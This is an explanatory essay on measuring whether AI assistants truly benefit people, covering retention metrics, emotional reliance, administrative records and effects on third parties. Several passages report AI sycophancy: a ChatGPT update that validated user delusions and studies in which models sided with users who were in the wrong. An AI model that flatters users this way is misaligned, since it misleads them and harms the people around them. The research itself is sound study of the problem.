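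In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the next day, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account reports what the A/B test showed about return visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The Decoder's summary of their findings, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that daily and weekly return rates were key measures of success at OpenAI, and that the new version did best in A/B tests because users came back more often.

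If so, return visits were as misleading as the ratings, which fits experiments in which people were more willing to return to flattering models. The experts' vague impression was a better guide, but one case can't show that such impressions are generally reliable. Testers may have had similar doubts about other releases and been wrong.

The investigation also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though the summary does not attribute all of these crises to this update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count, so even a hundred times as many cases would hardly change its return rate.

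In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said that the company measures success less by clicks or time spent than by whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a good sign. It also said that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The first criterion is close to task success, but counting returns also rewards any habit that the product creates. By October, according to The Decoder, the company aimed to increase daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

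### Heavy use and emotional reliance

The people who contribute most to usage figures may not benefit most. Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used a language model to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for 25 emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support. They focused on people who talked with ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of these voice users with heavy users, who had each ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day.

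Heavy users showed more emotional cues than the random sample, but even among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, most rarely or never showed most of the cues. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across the platform would hide this group. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

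Phang and colleagues also tracked heavy users over three months. The cues became less frequent or barely changed for most of them, but became more frequent for a small group. They could not tell whether the model or an event in those users' lives, such as a breakup, had caused the increase.

Usage data can mislead when users choose which features they use. On the platform, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text conversations. But in Fang and colleagues' four-week trial, which assigned voice or text at random, voice users did not clearly show more of these cues. People who wanted emotional conversations had probably chosen voice on the platform, which made voice look like the cause.

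Time spent has the same problem. People in the trial who used ChatGPT longer tended to socialize less by the end than at the start (a correlation of −0.22), though time spent accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in this change. Those who socialized less to begin with also used ChatGPT slightly more (−0.09), so some of them may have turned to it because they were already isolated.

A platform's logs show who stayed, which a survey may not. In *Living with AI Companions*, the study of Character.AI users, 439 of 1,182 people answered again after about a year, and 108 of them had stopped using chatbots. Retention was 75 percent among those who replied, but it could be anywhere from 28 to 91 percent for the whole sample, because nobody knows what the other 743 people did. The survey also measured wellbeing, which logs miss. People who kept using chatbots for companionship tended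 to have lower wellbeing, and the study links this to less contact with other people. But the study was observational, so people who were already doing worse may have been more likely to continue.

### Other reasons to stay or leave

If an employer requires its staff to use an assistant, retention will be close to 100 percent whatever the staff think of it. Researchers can exclude work accounts, or check whether the same employees use the assistant when it is optional.

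Some people keep using an assistant because they have no better option. Someone who can't afford a therapist may talk to a chatbot every night even though it helps only a little. Her use suggests that she prefers it to nothing, but not that it helps her much. If a cheap clinic opened nearby, she might stop using the chatbot even though it was as helpful as before.

Memory features make it harder for users to switch assistants. After a year, an assistant may have details of a user's job, health and family that she would have to explain again to a competing one. She might stay even if the competitor gave better advice. A company could test for this by letting a random group of users transfer their stored information to another assistant. If that group left at a much higher rate than other users, the effort of switching had been keeping some of them from leaving.

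Retention data can make a good assistant look bad, because people who leave once their problem is solved count as lost users. Most women in the Mexican trial of Mindsurf stopped using the app but kept the benefit. A company that judged the app by retention might have abandoned it.

### Asking people why they left and what they would accept to stop

An exit survey can separate people who have finished from people who have given up. Suppose 1,000 people try each of two assistants. After 30 days, 400 are still using the first and 500 the second, so the second has better retention. But half of the 600 people who left the first say that it solved their problem, compared with a tenth of the 500 who left the second. Counting these people as successes, along with those still using each assistant, gives 700 for the first and 550 for the second.

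This works only if enough people reply. If just 120 of the 600 answer and half of them say their problem was solved, the true number could be anywhere from 60 to 540. Paying a small random sample of former users to answer is better than showing everyone a form that most will ignore. Someone other than the assistant should ask the question, because the assistant might persuade users to stay or to give a kinder answer.

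Researchers can also measure how much people would pay for access. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people talked with four AI assistants and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who bid at least the cost of providing it could buy it at that cost, and anyone who bid less got nothing. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the subscription is worth to them. Someone who values it at $5 would miss a bargain by bidding $2 if it costs $3, and would overpay by bidding $8 if it costs $7. But people bid right after their conversations, so the bids resemble immediate approval.

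For regular users, it makes more sense to ask how much they would have to be paid to go without the assistant. *Putting a Price on Immobility* (2025) did this for food delivery. Respondents imagined choosing between keeping their delivery services and giving them all up for a month in return for varying amounts of cash. If half of an assistant's regular users would give it up for a month for $30, the median value they place on a month's use is $30. The evidence would be more convincing if the offers were real.

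A high price can still reflect dependence, because someone with a strong habit will also demand more to break it. To find out whether people are better off with the assistant, researchers could randomly choose half of those who accept a given payment to go without the assistant for a month, then compare the two groups' wellbeing or work. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments of this kind on social media, in which people induced to stop were no less happy, and some were happier. An experiment on assistants would miss anyone who turned down the money. These people, like the software developers who refused to work without AI, may be the ones who gain most from it or who find it hardest to stop.

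## Administrative and other independent records

Usage data covers only what people do inside a product, and the company that collects it has a stake in the result. Employers, tax authorities, hospitals, schools, courts and lenders keep records on millions of people, usually for reasons unrelated to AI assistants. Researchers can use these administrative records to find out whether people who had an assistant fared differently from people who didn't.

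Users don't fill in these records, so a user who feels well advised can't raise the measured benefit by saying so. Most records begin years before the assistant was introduced, which gives researchers a baseline without advance planning. Few people drop out, because someone who ignores every survey still appears in payroll records. The main exceptions are people who emigrate, work for cash or move somewhere that keeps separate records.

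| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll and tax | Earnings, employer, paid hours | Pay can stay the same while the work gets easier |
| Hospital | Diagnoses, admissions, deaths | Admissions can rise because people seek help sooner |
| School | Attendance, grades, graduation | Homework grades may reflect the assistant's writing |
| Court | Evictions, judgments, bankruptcies | Disputes that people settle privately don't appear |
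| Credit | Debts, missed payments | Someone may pay on time by spending less on food |

### How researchers link people to their records

Suppose a trial gives a randomly chosen half of a group of job seekers an assistant, and the researchers want to know what everyone earns two years later. They would go through five steps:

1. **Consent.** They ask participants at the outset for permission to obtain particular records over a stated period. If they wait until later, people whom the assistant served badly may be more likely to refuse. Ethics authorities sometimes waive written consent and let people opt out instead.
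2. **Identifiers.** They collect something that also appears in the records. A national personal number works best. Without one, they have to rely on names, birth dates and addresses, which people misspell or change.
3. **Matching.** The agency that holds the records finds each participant's file. A wrong match gives a participant a stranger's earnings. If 10 percent of matches are wrong in both groups, a true gain of 2 percent will look like about 1.8 percent. Missing matches can do more damage if they are commoner in one group.
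4. **Access.** The agency replaces the identifiers with codes, and approved researchers typically analyze the data on a secure server.
5. **Lag.** The researchers wait until the records are complete. Sweden's national breast cancer register, for example, receives 98.5 percent of diagnoses within a year, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography*.

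### Danish workers who use chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys about chatbots to official records of pay and hours. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they invited 115,000 Danes in 11 occupations, including teachers, accountants and software developers. Each survey drew about 25,000 complete responses, from 7,000 workplaces. The researchers drew their sample from the official registers, which let them match every respondent by personal number. Only about 22 percent replied, but the registers also cover those who didn't, so the researchers could check that respondents resembled the population in age, earnings and wealth.

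Users reported that chatbots saved them an average of 2.8 percent of their working time. The figure ranged from 0.6 percent among teachers whose schools did not encourage chatbots to 6.8 percent among marketing professionals whose employers did.

Nobody had assigned chatbots at random, so the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. It compares how much each group changed:

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

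Suppose users' average pay rises from $5,000 to $5,300 a month, while non-users' pay rises from $4,800 to $5,050. Users now earn $250 more than non-users, but they already earned $200 more before chatbots existed, so the estimated effect is $50. This estimate is correct only if both groups' pay would have risen equally without chatbots. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two groups' pay moved together in earlier years.

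In the Danish data, chatbot users earned 4 to 9 percent more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor had an employer that encouraged them. That whole gap already existed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A researcher who used a survey to compare users' pay with non-users' pay in 2024 would have attributed the whole gap to chatbots.

The 2025 version used records up to June 2024 and found effects close to zero, ruling out average changes of more than 1 percent in earnings or recorded hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) extended the records to December 2024 and again found effects close to zero. It could rule out only changes of more than 2 percent, probably because, among other changes, it estimated each year's effect separately. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, had no detectable gain in pay.

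The method can't detect an effect that changed everyone's pay equally, but there was little sign of one. The 11 occupations' share of all earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20 percent, and 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

Job changes were the exception. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the time users worked in their latest occupation rose by about 4 percent of a full-time job relative to non-users, meaning users were more likely to have recently moved into it. The link between AI use and job changes was strongest in IT support and also appeared among office clerks. Earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

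Chatbots may have helped these people do unfamiliar work, but people who have just started a new job may also find a chatbot especially useful. The earnings comparison is even weaker, because people often change occupation for better pay. A fairer test would compare these people with others who changed occupation without using chatbots.

### Why pay might not show a benefit

The flat earnings could mean that chatbots saved less time than people thought, as AI tools did in METR's first trial, but pay is a poor test of this. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated in the 2025 version of their paper that only 3 to 7 percent of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. At that rate, saving 2.8 percent of working time would raise pay by 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

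An effect that small is very hard to detect because individual earnings vary so much. The standard deviation of changes in earnings among similar Danish workers was about 30 percentage points. By the formula used earlier for regret scores, a simple comparison of earnings growth would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 percent, but only about 1,600 for a gain of 3 percent. The records are therefore good evidence that workers did not receive most of the reported gain as pay, but they provide little evidence about whether the gain was real.

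The benefit may instead have gone to employers. In the 2025 version, 80 percent of users who saved time spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. If they got more done for the same pay, their employers gained. But some of the extra work existed only because of AI, such as checking whether students had used it for their homework. The researchers couldn't test whether firms became more profitable, because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022. Workers may also have found the same hours less tiring, which payroll records don't measure.

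It may also have been too early. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first used AI in 2023. Two years later, employment at these firms was about 6 percent lower, relative to its earlier trend, than at firms that reported no AI use. By late 2025, the gap was 11 percent. The gap came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which hired fewer people rather than laying more off. Wages did not change.

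Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and ruled out differences above 2 percent. Timing can't fully explain the disagreement, because the gap that Bonin and colleagues found had already reached 6 percent at about the point where Humlum and Vestergaard's records end. The two studies also defined adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard used workers' reports that their employer encouraged chatbots, while Bonin and colleagues used firms' own reports of first using AI. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, since a firm's decisions about AI and hiring may belong to the same plan. But their results show that employment can change while pay stays flat, so a researcher who checks only pay may miss the effect.

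The reported savings have probably grown since 2024 as well. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Nine percent of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If those reports are even roughly accurate, a new study of pay records should look at these workers separately, because an average over everyone would dilute any effect on them.

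### Breast cancers that appear after screening

Some health records come closer to measuring realized benefit because they contain events that matter in themselves. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In the group screened without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the riskier ones. Two radiologists then read roughly the riskiest tenth, and one radiologist read each of the others.

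| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| The same, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12 percent fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but this difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), had defined success as at most 20 percent more of these cancers, because AI also reduces radiologists' workload. The result narrowly met that standard. The trial shows that screening with AI was not much worse on this measure and required about 44 percent fewer readings, but it doesn't establish that AI was better.

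The detection rate looked much more impressive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers. The published figures imply about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76.

Finding more cancers does not always help women, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and women treated for them go through surgery or radiation without benefit. The trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), covered about 80,000 of the women. AI-supported screening found 41 more cancers than standard screening, and cancers in situ, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, accounted for 22 of that difference.

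Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test because they generally have a worse outlook. If AI helps radiologists catch more of the dangerous cancers, fewer should appear between screenings, whereas finding only harmless ones would not lower that number. In the trial, the number fell by 11, while screening found 76 extra cancers. The other 65 were not necessarily harmless, since some might have turned up at the next screening or years later. The trial covered only one round of screening, so it can't show how many were harmless.

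The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent has some of the same weakness. Researchers calculate this share by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the number that appeared later. With 338 found, the share would have reached 338/(338 + 93), or 78.4 percent, even if the number of later cancers had not fallen.

The better measure, cancers that appear between screenings, took much longer. The registration allowed 43 months for it, compared with 15 months for the detection rate. For the first report, Lång and colleagues looked participants up in the regional cancer registry. Because doctors' reports reach the registry late, they also read the patient records of every woman called back after screening and confirmed cancers from tissue samples. A cancer that appears between screenings usually involves no callback, so finding it probably depends more on complete records.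 The researchers planned to wait another six months after the two-year follow-up for reports to arrive, according to DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*.

The radiologists knew which women were in the AI group, but the women did not. If the women had known, some might have ignored a lump because they trusted the AI, and a delayed diagnosis could have kept their cancer out of the count. Even this measure is a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, which are rarer and would take longer to count.

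### What institutions leave out

Institutions record what they need in order to pay, treat, teach or judge people. The tax authority has a record of what the woman in the new city earns, but not of whether she dreads going to work. Her employer may record 37 hours a week when she works 45. Prescribing and cost records, such as those from Penda Health's clinics, show what patients received but not whether they felt better.

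An assistant can also affect whether an event is recorded. Suppose 100 people have a serious infection and 60 of them would normally go to the hospital. If an assistant persuades 20 more to go, hospital records will show a third more infections, even though the assistant has helped. If it persuades 20 of the 60 to stay home, the records will show a third fewer, even though it has put those people in danger. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing events that are recorded whatever people decide, such as deaths.

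### When an assistant writes the record

Administrative records ranked as the measure least open to the assistant's influence, provided the assistant doesn't help write them. That condition is becoming harder to meet in American medicine, where many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the notes. Those notes support the visit's billing code, and more complex visits get codes that pay more.

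Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had adopted AI scribes. HLTH (2026) reports that the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because these codes were becoming more common elsewhere too. Trilliant Health also suggests that doctors may previously have underbilled because their notes were incomplete.

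A University of California, San Francisco study, described by Digital Health Insights, compared 1,565 doctors across 1.2 million visits. Doctors with AI scribes billed 1.81 more units of work per week than their colleagues, but they also saw 0.8 more patients. The difference per visit was only 0.04 units, and insurers did not deny more of their claims.

Insurers and hospitals disagree about what the higher codes mean, and both have money at stake. OPEN MINDS's *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million* reports that an analysis of Blue Cross Blue Shield claims linked AI coding tools to $663 million in inpatient spending over three years. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) replies that clinicians determine the level of care, and that some insurers use automated tools to cut payments without reading the notes. If both are right, software affects both the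 codes hospitals submit and the amounts insurers pay.

Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from the codes even if every code is accurate. They often compare the number of deaths with the number they would expect from patients' recorded diagnoses. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients are equally ill, 20 die in each, and only one group's doctors use a scribe. In the group without a scribe, researchers expect 20 deaths, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 20/20 = 1. In the other group, the scribe's fuller notes add diagnoses that doctors used to leave out, which raises the expected number to 25 and lowers the ratio to 20/25 = 0.8. The scribe will seem to have prevented a fifth of the expected deaths, although the same number of people died in both groups.

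The same thing can happen outside medicine. An employee's tax record usually rests on what her employer reports, but a self-employed person may have an assistant prepare her return. If the assistant finds more deductions, her taxable income will fall even though she is better off. A student's homework grade may reflect the assistant's essay. The number of claims in a small court may rise because assistants make them easy to write.

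Researchers can often find a related record that the assistant didn't help produce. They can use supervised exams instead of homework, a judge's ruling instead of the number of filings, or laboratory results instead of diagnosis codes. If they need the codes, they can have human coders assign new ones to a random sample of visits from both groups. The coders would work from recordings, without knowing which visits had a scribe. If the study concerns a different assistant, such as one that advises patients, researchers can have doctors in both groups use the same scribe, so that its effect on the codes is similar in each.

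## Effects on people other than the user

A third-party effect is a gain or loss that the assistant causes to someone other than its user. For example, when the woman with the job offer accepted it and moved to another city, some other applicant didn't get the job. Her tax record shows her raise but not that applicant's loss, and her regret score, wellbeing and visits to the assistant don't reflect the loss either. Every measure researchers take from the user can look favorable even if someone else loses as much as she gained.

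Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply for 20 jobs, and a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant for their applications. Employers hire 13 of the 50 people with the assistant (26 percent) and 7 of the 50 without it (14 percent). An ordinary randomized trial would estimate that the assistant raised a person's chance of getting a job by 12 percentage points. But there are only 20 jobs. Without the assistant, each group would have filled about ten, so the assistant moved about three jobs from one group to the other and created none.

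The trial is flawed because its comparison group does not show how people would fare if nobody had the assistant. Competing with people who had it cut the comparison group's hiring rate from 20 to 14 percent. Half of the 12-point difference between the groups is therefore a loss to the comparison group, and only the other half is a gain to people with the assistant. This violates the stable unit treatment value assumption, which says that one person's outcome does not depend on whether someone else gets the treatment. Random assignment cannot guarantee that this assumption holds.

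The assistant could also affect how well people are matched to jobs. With the total still at 20, people could gain overall if better applications helped employers see who suited which job, or lose overall if the assistant made weak applicants look strong.

### Job applicants and the employers who read their letters

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short tasks. In April 2023 the site gave workers on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a cover letter with one click. Employers could not see who had used it. Workers with access became about 5 percent more likely to hear back from an employer, although this estimate did not hold in all of the researchers' checks. They found no sign that employers as a whole hired more people.

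Employers lost some information about applicants once the tool arrived. Tailoring a letter to the job had helped workers stand out, but the correlation between tailoring and hearing back fell by 52 percent. Employers paid more attention to workers' past ratings, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started. A study that followed only the tool's users would leave out newcomers who couldn't afford the plan.

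In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the same site to simulate a market in which employers could learn nothing about workers' ability from their letters. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often than before and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent, because workers had to compete on price. Employers ended up slightly better off, since lower wages made up for weaker hires. Asking the employers who read the letters would therefore not have revealed the harm, which fell mostly on workers. Galdin and Silbert deliberately left out everything else that AI might change, such as how well people do the work.

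An earlier experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023), was more encouraging. Job seekers with writing help were 8 percent more likely to get hired, and employers rated them no differently from other hires, which suggests that the help did not mislead employers. But the 8 percent comes from comparing people who were competing in the same market, so it may include losses to people without help, just as the 12 points did.

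AI help for employers can also harm job applicants. In an experiment reported in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), an online job site offered randomly chosen new employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers were 19 percent more likely to post a job and spent 44 percent less time writing, but they made no more hires. Many of the extra posts came from people who were not serious about hiring, and the AI's drafts were vaguer about the skills required. An earlier version of the paper, *More, but Worse* (2024), reports 106,565 additional applications to these posts. Wiles and Horton estimate that job seekers lost six times as much per post as employers gained in time.

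### The other person in a quarrel

An assistant can also affect people who aren't competing with its user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examined what happens when people ask AI about their conflicts with others.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 percent of statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents.

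Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. One also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether people believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their past with a flattering or an unflattering model for eight rounds.

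The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the flattering replies, on scales from 1 to 7, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
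| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Willingness to ask it again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

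Willingness to repair covered apologizing, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behavior. In real conflicts, this willingness was about 10 percent lower after flattery. A developer who looked only at the last four rows would choose the flattering model. Similarly, Claude's users gave more thumbs-up ratings to conversations that risked leading them astray.

Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Of those who had received criticism, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference. People trusted replies less if they thought an AI had written them, but such replies influenced them just as much.

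The study recorded what users intended to do, but nobody asked the friend, partner or colleague what happened next. For the real disputes, the researchers had only the participant's account, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. Outside readers had judged the participant to be at fault only in the imagined disputes. No group received neutral replies, which Cheng and colleagues found people often took as approval, and no group went without advice. The gap may therefore come partly from criticism that made people more willing to apologize than they would have been by themselves. The participants were all in the United States, and newer models may flatter people more or less than the ones tested.

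### Students, code reviewers and colleagues

People who receive work that a user produced with AI are often easier to find and question. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) questioned such recipients in a machine learning course at Princeton University in fall 2025. Eleven teaching assistants graded homework for 88 students, and written comments were optional. For a randomly chosen half of the 2,828 answers, the assistants saw an AI-written draft comment after grading and could edit, send or ignore it.

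The drafts raised the share of answers that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points (interval 8.6 to 13.0), from about a fifth to about a third. Students rated the usefulness of the comments at 3.48 out of 5 when a draft had been available and 3.47 when it hadn't. Three course experts compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which group each comment came from. They preferred the comment from the group with drafts in 62 percent of pairs, the other comment in 4 percent, and neither in the rest.

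Measures taken from the teaching assistants would have made the tool look like a failure. They spent about 11 seconds more per answer when they had a draft, and their average rating of the drafts' usefulness fell from 3.38 on the first assignment to 2.76 on the last. The benefit went to the students, who received a larger number of useful comments, although the average comment was no more useful. Even the students' ratings did not capture most of this benefit, because students can't rate comments they never received.

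The study did not test whether students learned more. The same teaching assistants also handled both halves of the answers. If the drafts took time the assistants would otherwise have spent commenting on the other half, the true increase in comments was smaller than 10.8 points.

When AI helps some programmers produce more code, others can end up with more to review. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa et al., 2025) examined Microsoft-owned open-source projects after GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021, comparing projects in programming languages that Copilot supported with projects in other languages. The least active contributors submitted 17.7 percent more changes for review. The most experienced contributors reviewed 6.5 percent more code, and their own coding activity fell by 19 percent. A study of only the least active contributors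 would have counted the gain in submissions and missed the effects on experienced contributors.

Giving reviewers an AI tool of their own did not solve the problem. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, by three of the same researchers (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026), followed projects that adopted an AI code reviewer in 2025. Reviews of changes submitted by people became faster, but the number of submitted changes rose sharply at first, which left maintainers with more reviewing. Over time, people submitted fewer changes and automated accounts submitted more, and the automated changes took longer to review. Neither study assigned projects at random, so other differences between the projects could explain part of the results.

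Researchers can also ask reviewers directly. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 26 percent of reviewers called low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers a major problem, and another 35 percent called them a minor issue.

Most of the evidence from offices comes from complaints. Fortune (2025) reported a survey of 1,150 American employees in which 40 percent said they had received "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work, in the past month. They said they lost almost two hours to each piece. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites a similar survey, in which 38 percent of desk workers had received such work and estimated that it took up 3.4 hours a month. These figures rely on people recognizing AI-generated work, which senders often don't disclose. They also don't show how many hours people used to lose to careless human work,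 or how often a colleague's use of AI made the recipient's job easier.

AI assistance may also affect colleagues by reducing how often users ask them for help. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), 248 office workers and other professionals read descriptions of work done with or without AI and said how likely they would be to ask colleagues for help afterwards. They said they would be less likely to ask after using AI, especially for brainstorming, although the effect was weaker when colleagues could see the AI being used. It is unclear whether this harms colleagues, since some would miss the contact and others would welcome fewer interruptions.

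### How to detect these effects

The cheapest method is to ask the other party. Researchers could extend the experiment on quarrels by recruiting both people in a conflict, giving one of them an assistant randomly chosen to be flattering or unflattering, and questioning each person separately a month later. Both would have to agree to take part, which probably rules out the worst conflicts.

This method works only when researchers can tell who the other party is. For example, an applicant who lost a job to someone with AI help can't be identified and doesn't know it happened. Researchers can instead randomize whole groups. If they give the assistant to half of a company's teams and measure each team's total output, time that one member saves and another spends on corrections will cancel out.

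Randomizing groups requires more people, because members of a team tend to have similar results. The required number of participants is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of each team and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two of its members. With teams of 10 and ρ = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45. A trial that needed 175 people in each group would now need about 254, or 26 teams. The teams also have to be fairly separate. If one team's poor code goes to another team for review, the harm will end up in the wrong group.

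A third method varies the share of people who get help. Return to the 100 applicants, and suppose that an applicant with help is always 13/7 times as likely to get a job as one without it:

| Applicants with help | Hiring rate with help | Hiring rate without help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% |
| 25 | 31% | 16% |
| 50 | 26% | 14% |
| 75 | 23% | 12% |
| 100 | 20% | – |

However many applicants already use the assistant, those without it have good reason to get it. Once everyone has it, each applicant has the same chance of success as at the start but is worse off by whatever the assistant cost. A trial conducted while few applicants have the assistant would show large gains, but these would disappear as its use spread.

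Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* to study job counseling in France, and it would suit a trial of AI help equally well. The program gave unemployed young graduates a personal caseworker at a private agency. The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local labor markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered counseling (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent), then randomly chose which job seekers got the offers. Unlike an ordinary trial, this design shows what happens when nobody has help, because some markets received no offers.

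The results after eight months, as summarized by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials, can be set beside the invented example. Both columns are in percentage points:

| Comparison | What it estimates | 100 applicants | French trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with and without help in the same market | The result of an ordinary trial | +12 | +2.5 |
| People without help and people in markets with no help | The loss to people without help | −6 | −2.1 |
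| People with help and people in markets with no help | The gain to people with help | +6 | +0.4 |

An ordinary trial would have reported a gain of 2.5 percentage points in long-term employment, even though people offered counseling were hardly better off than they would have been without the program. In the most competitive job markets, people who were not offered counseling were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work than people in markets with no program. After a year, the gap between people who were offered counseling and those who were not had disappeared.

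The loss of 2.1 points is uncertain, because it was statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. It also did not clearly grow with the share of people offered the program, although it should have if those people were taking others' jobs. The study may have been too small to show this. But Crépon and colleagues had no data on job seekers who were ineligible for the program, such as less educated people, and some of them may have lost jobs too. An AI trial would face a further difficulty because chatbots are available everywhere, but researchers could still vary access to a specialized or paid tool.

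### Whose interests should count?

When a study finds that an assistant's users gained but other people lost, there is no agreement on whether those losses should reduce the assistant's measured benefit.

One view is that an assistant works for its user, as a lawyer or career adviser does. People don't judge a career adviser by subtracting the disappointment of rival applicants from her client's gain. If they did, helping anyone get a job would count for almost nothing, even though the rivals had no right to the job and weren't wronged. The assistant also hears only one side of a dispute, so it is poorly placed to weigh the other side's interests.

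The opposing view is that a loss to somebody outside the conversation is just as real. Cheng and colleagues want developers to focus less on short-term satisfaction and more on long-term social outcomes. In MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, Wiles says that from a central planner's perspective, the AI drafts were "a costly tool to introduce to the marketplace". Scale strengthens this argument, because a company whose assistant helps millions of applicants affects the labor market in a way that one career adviser hardly does, and many of the people who lose out are the company's own customers.

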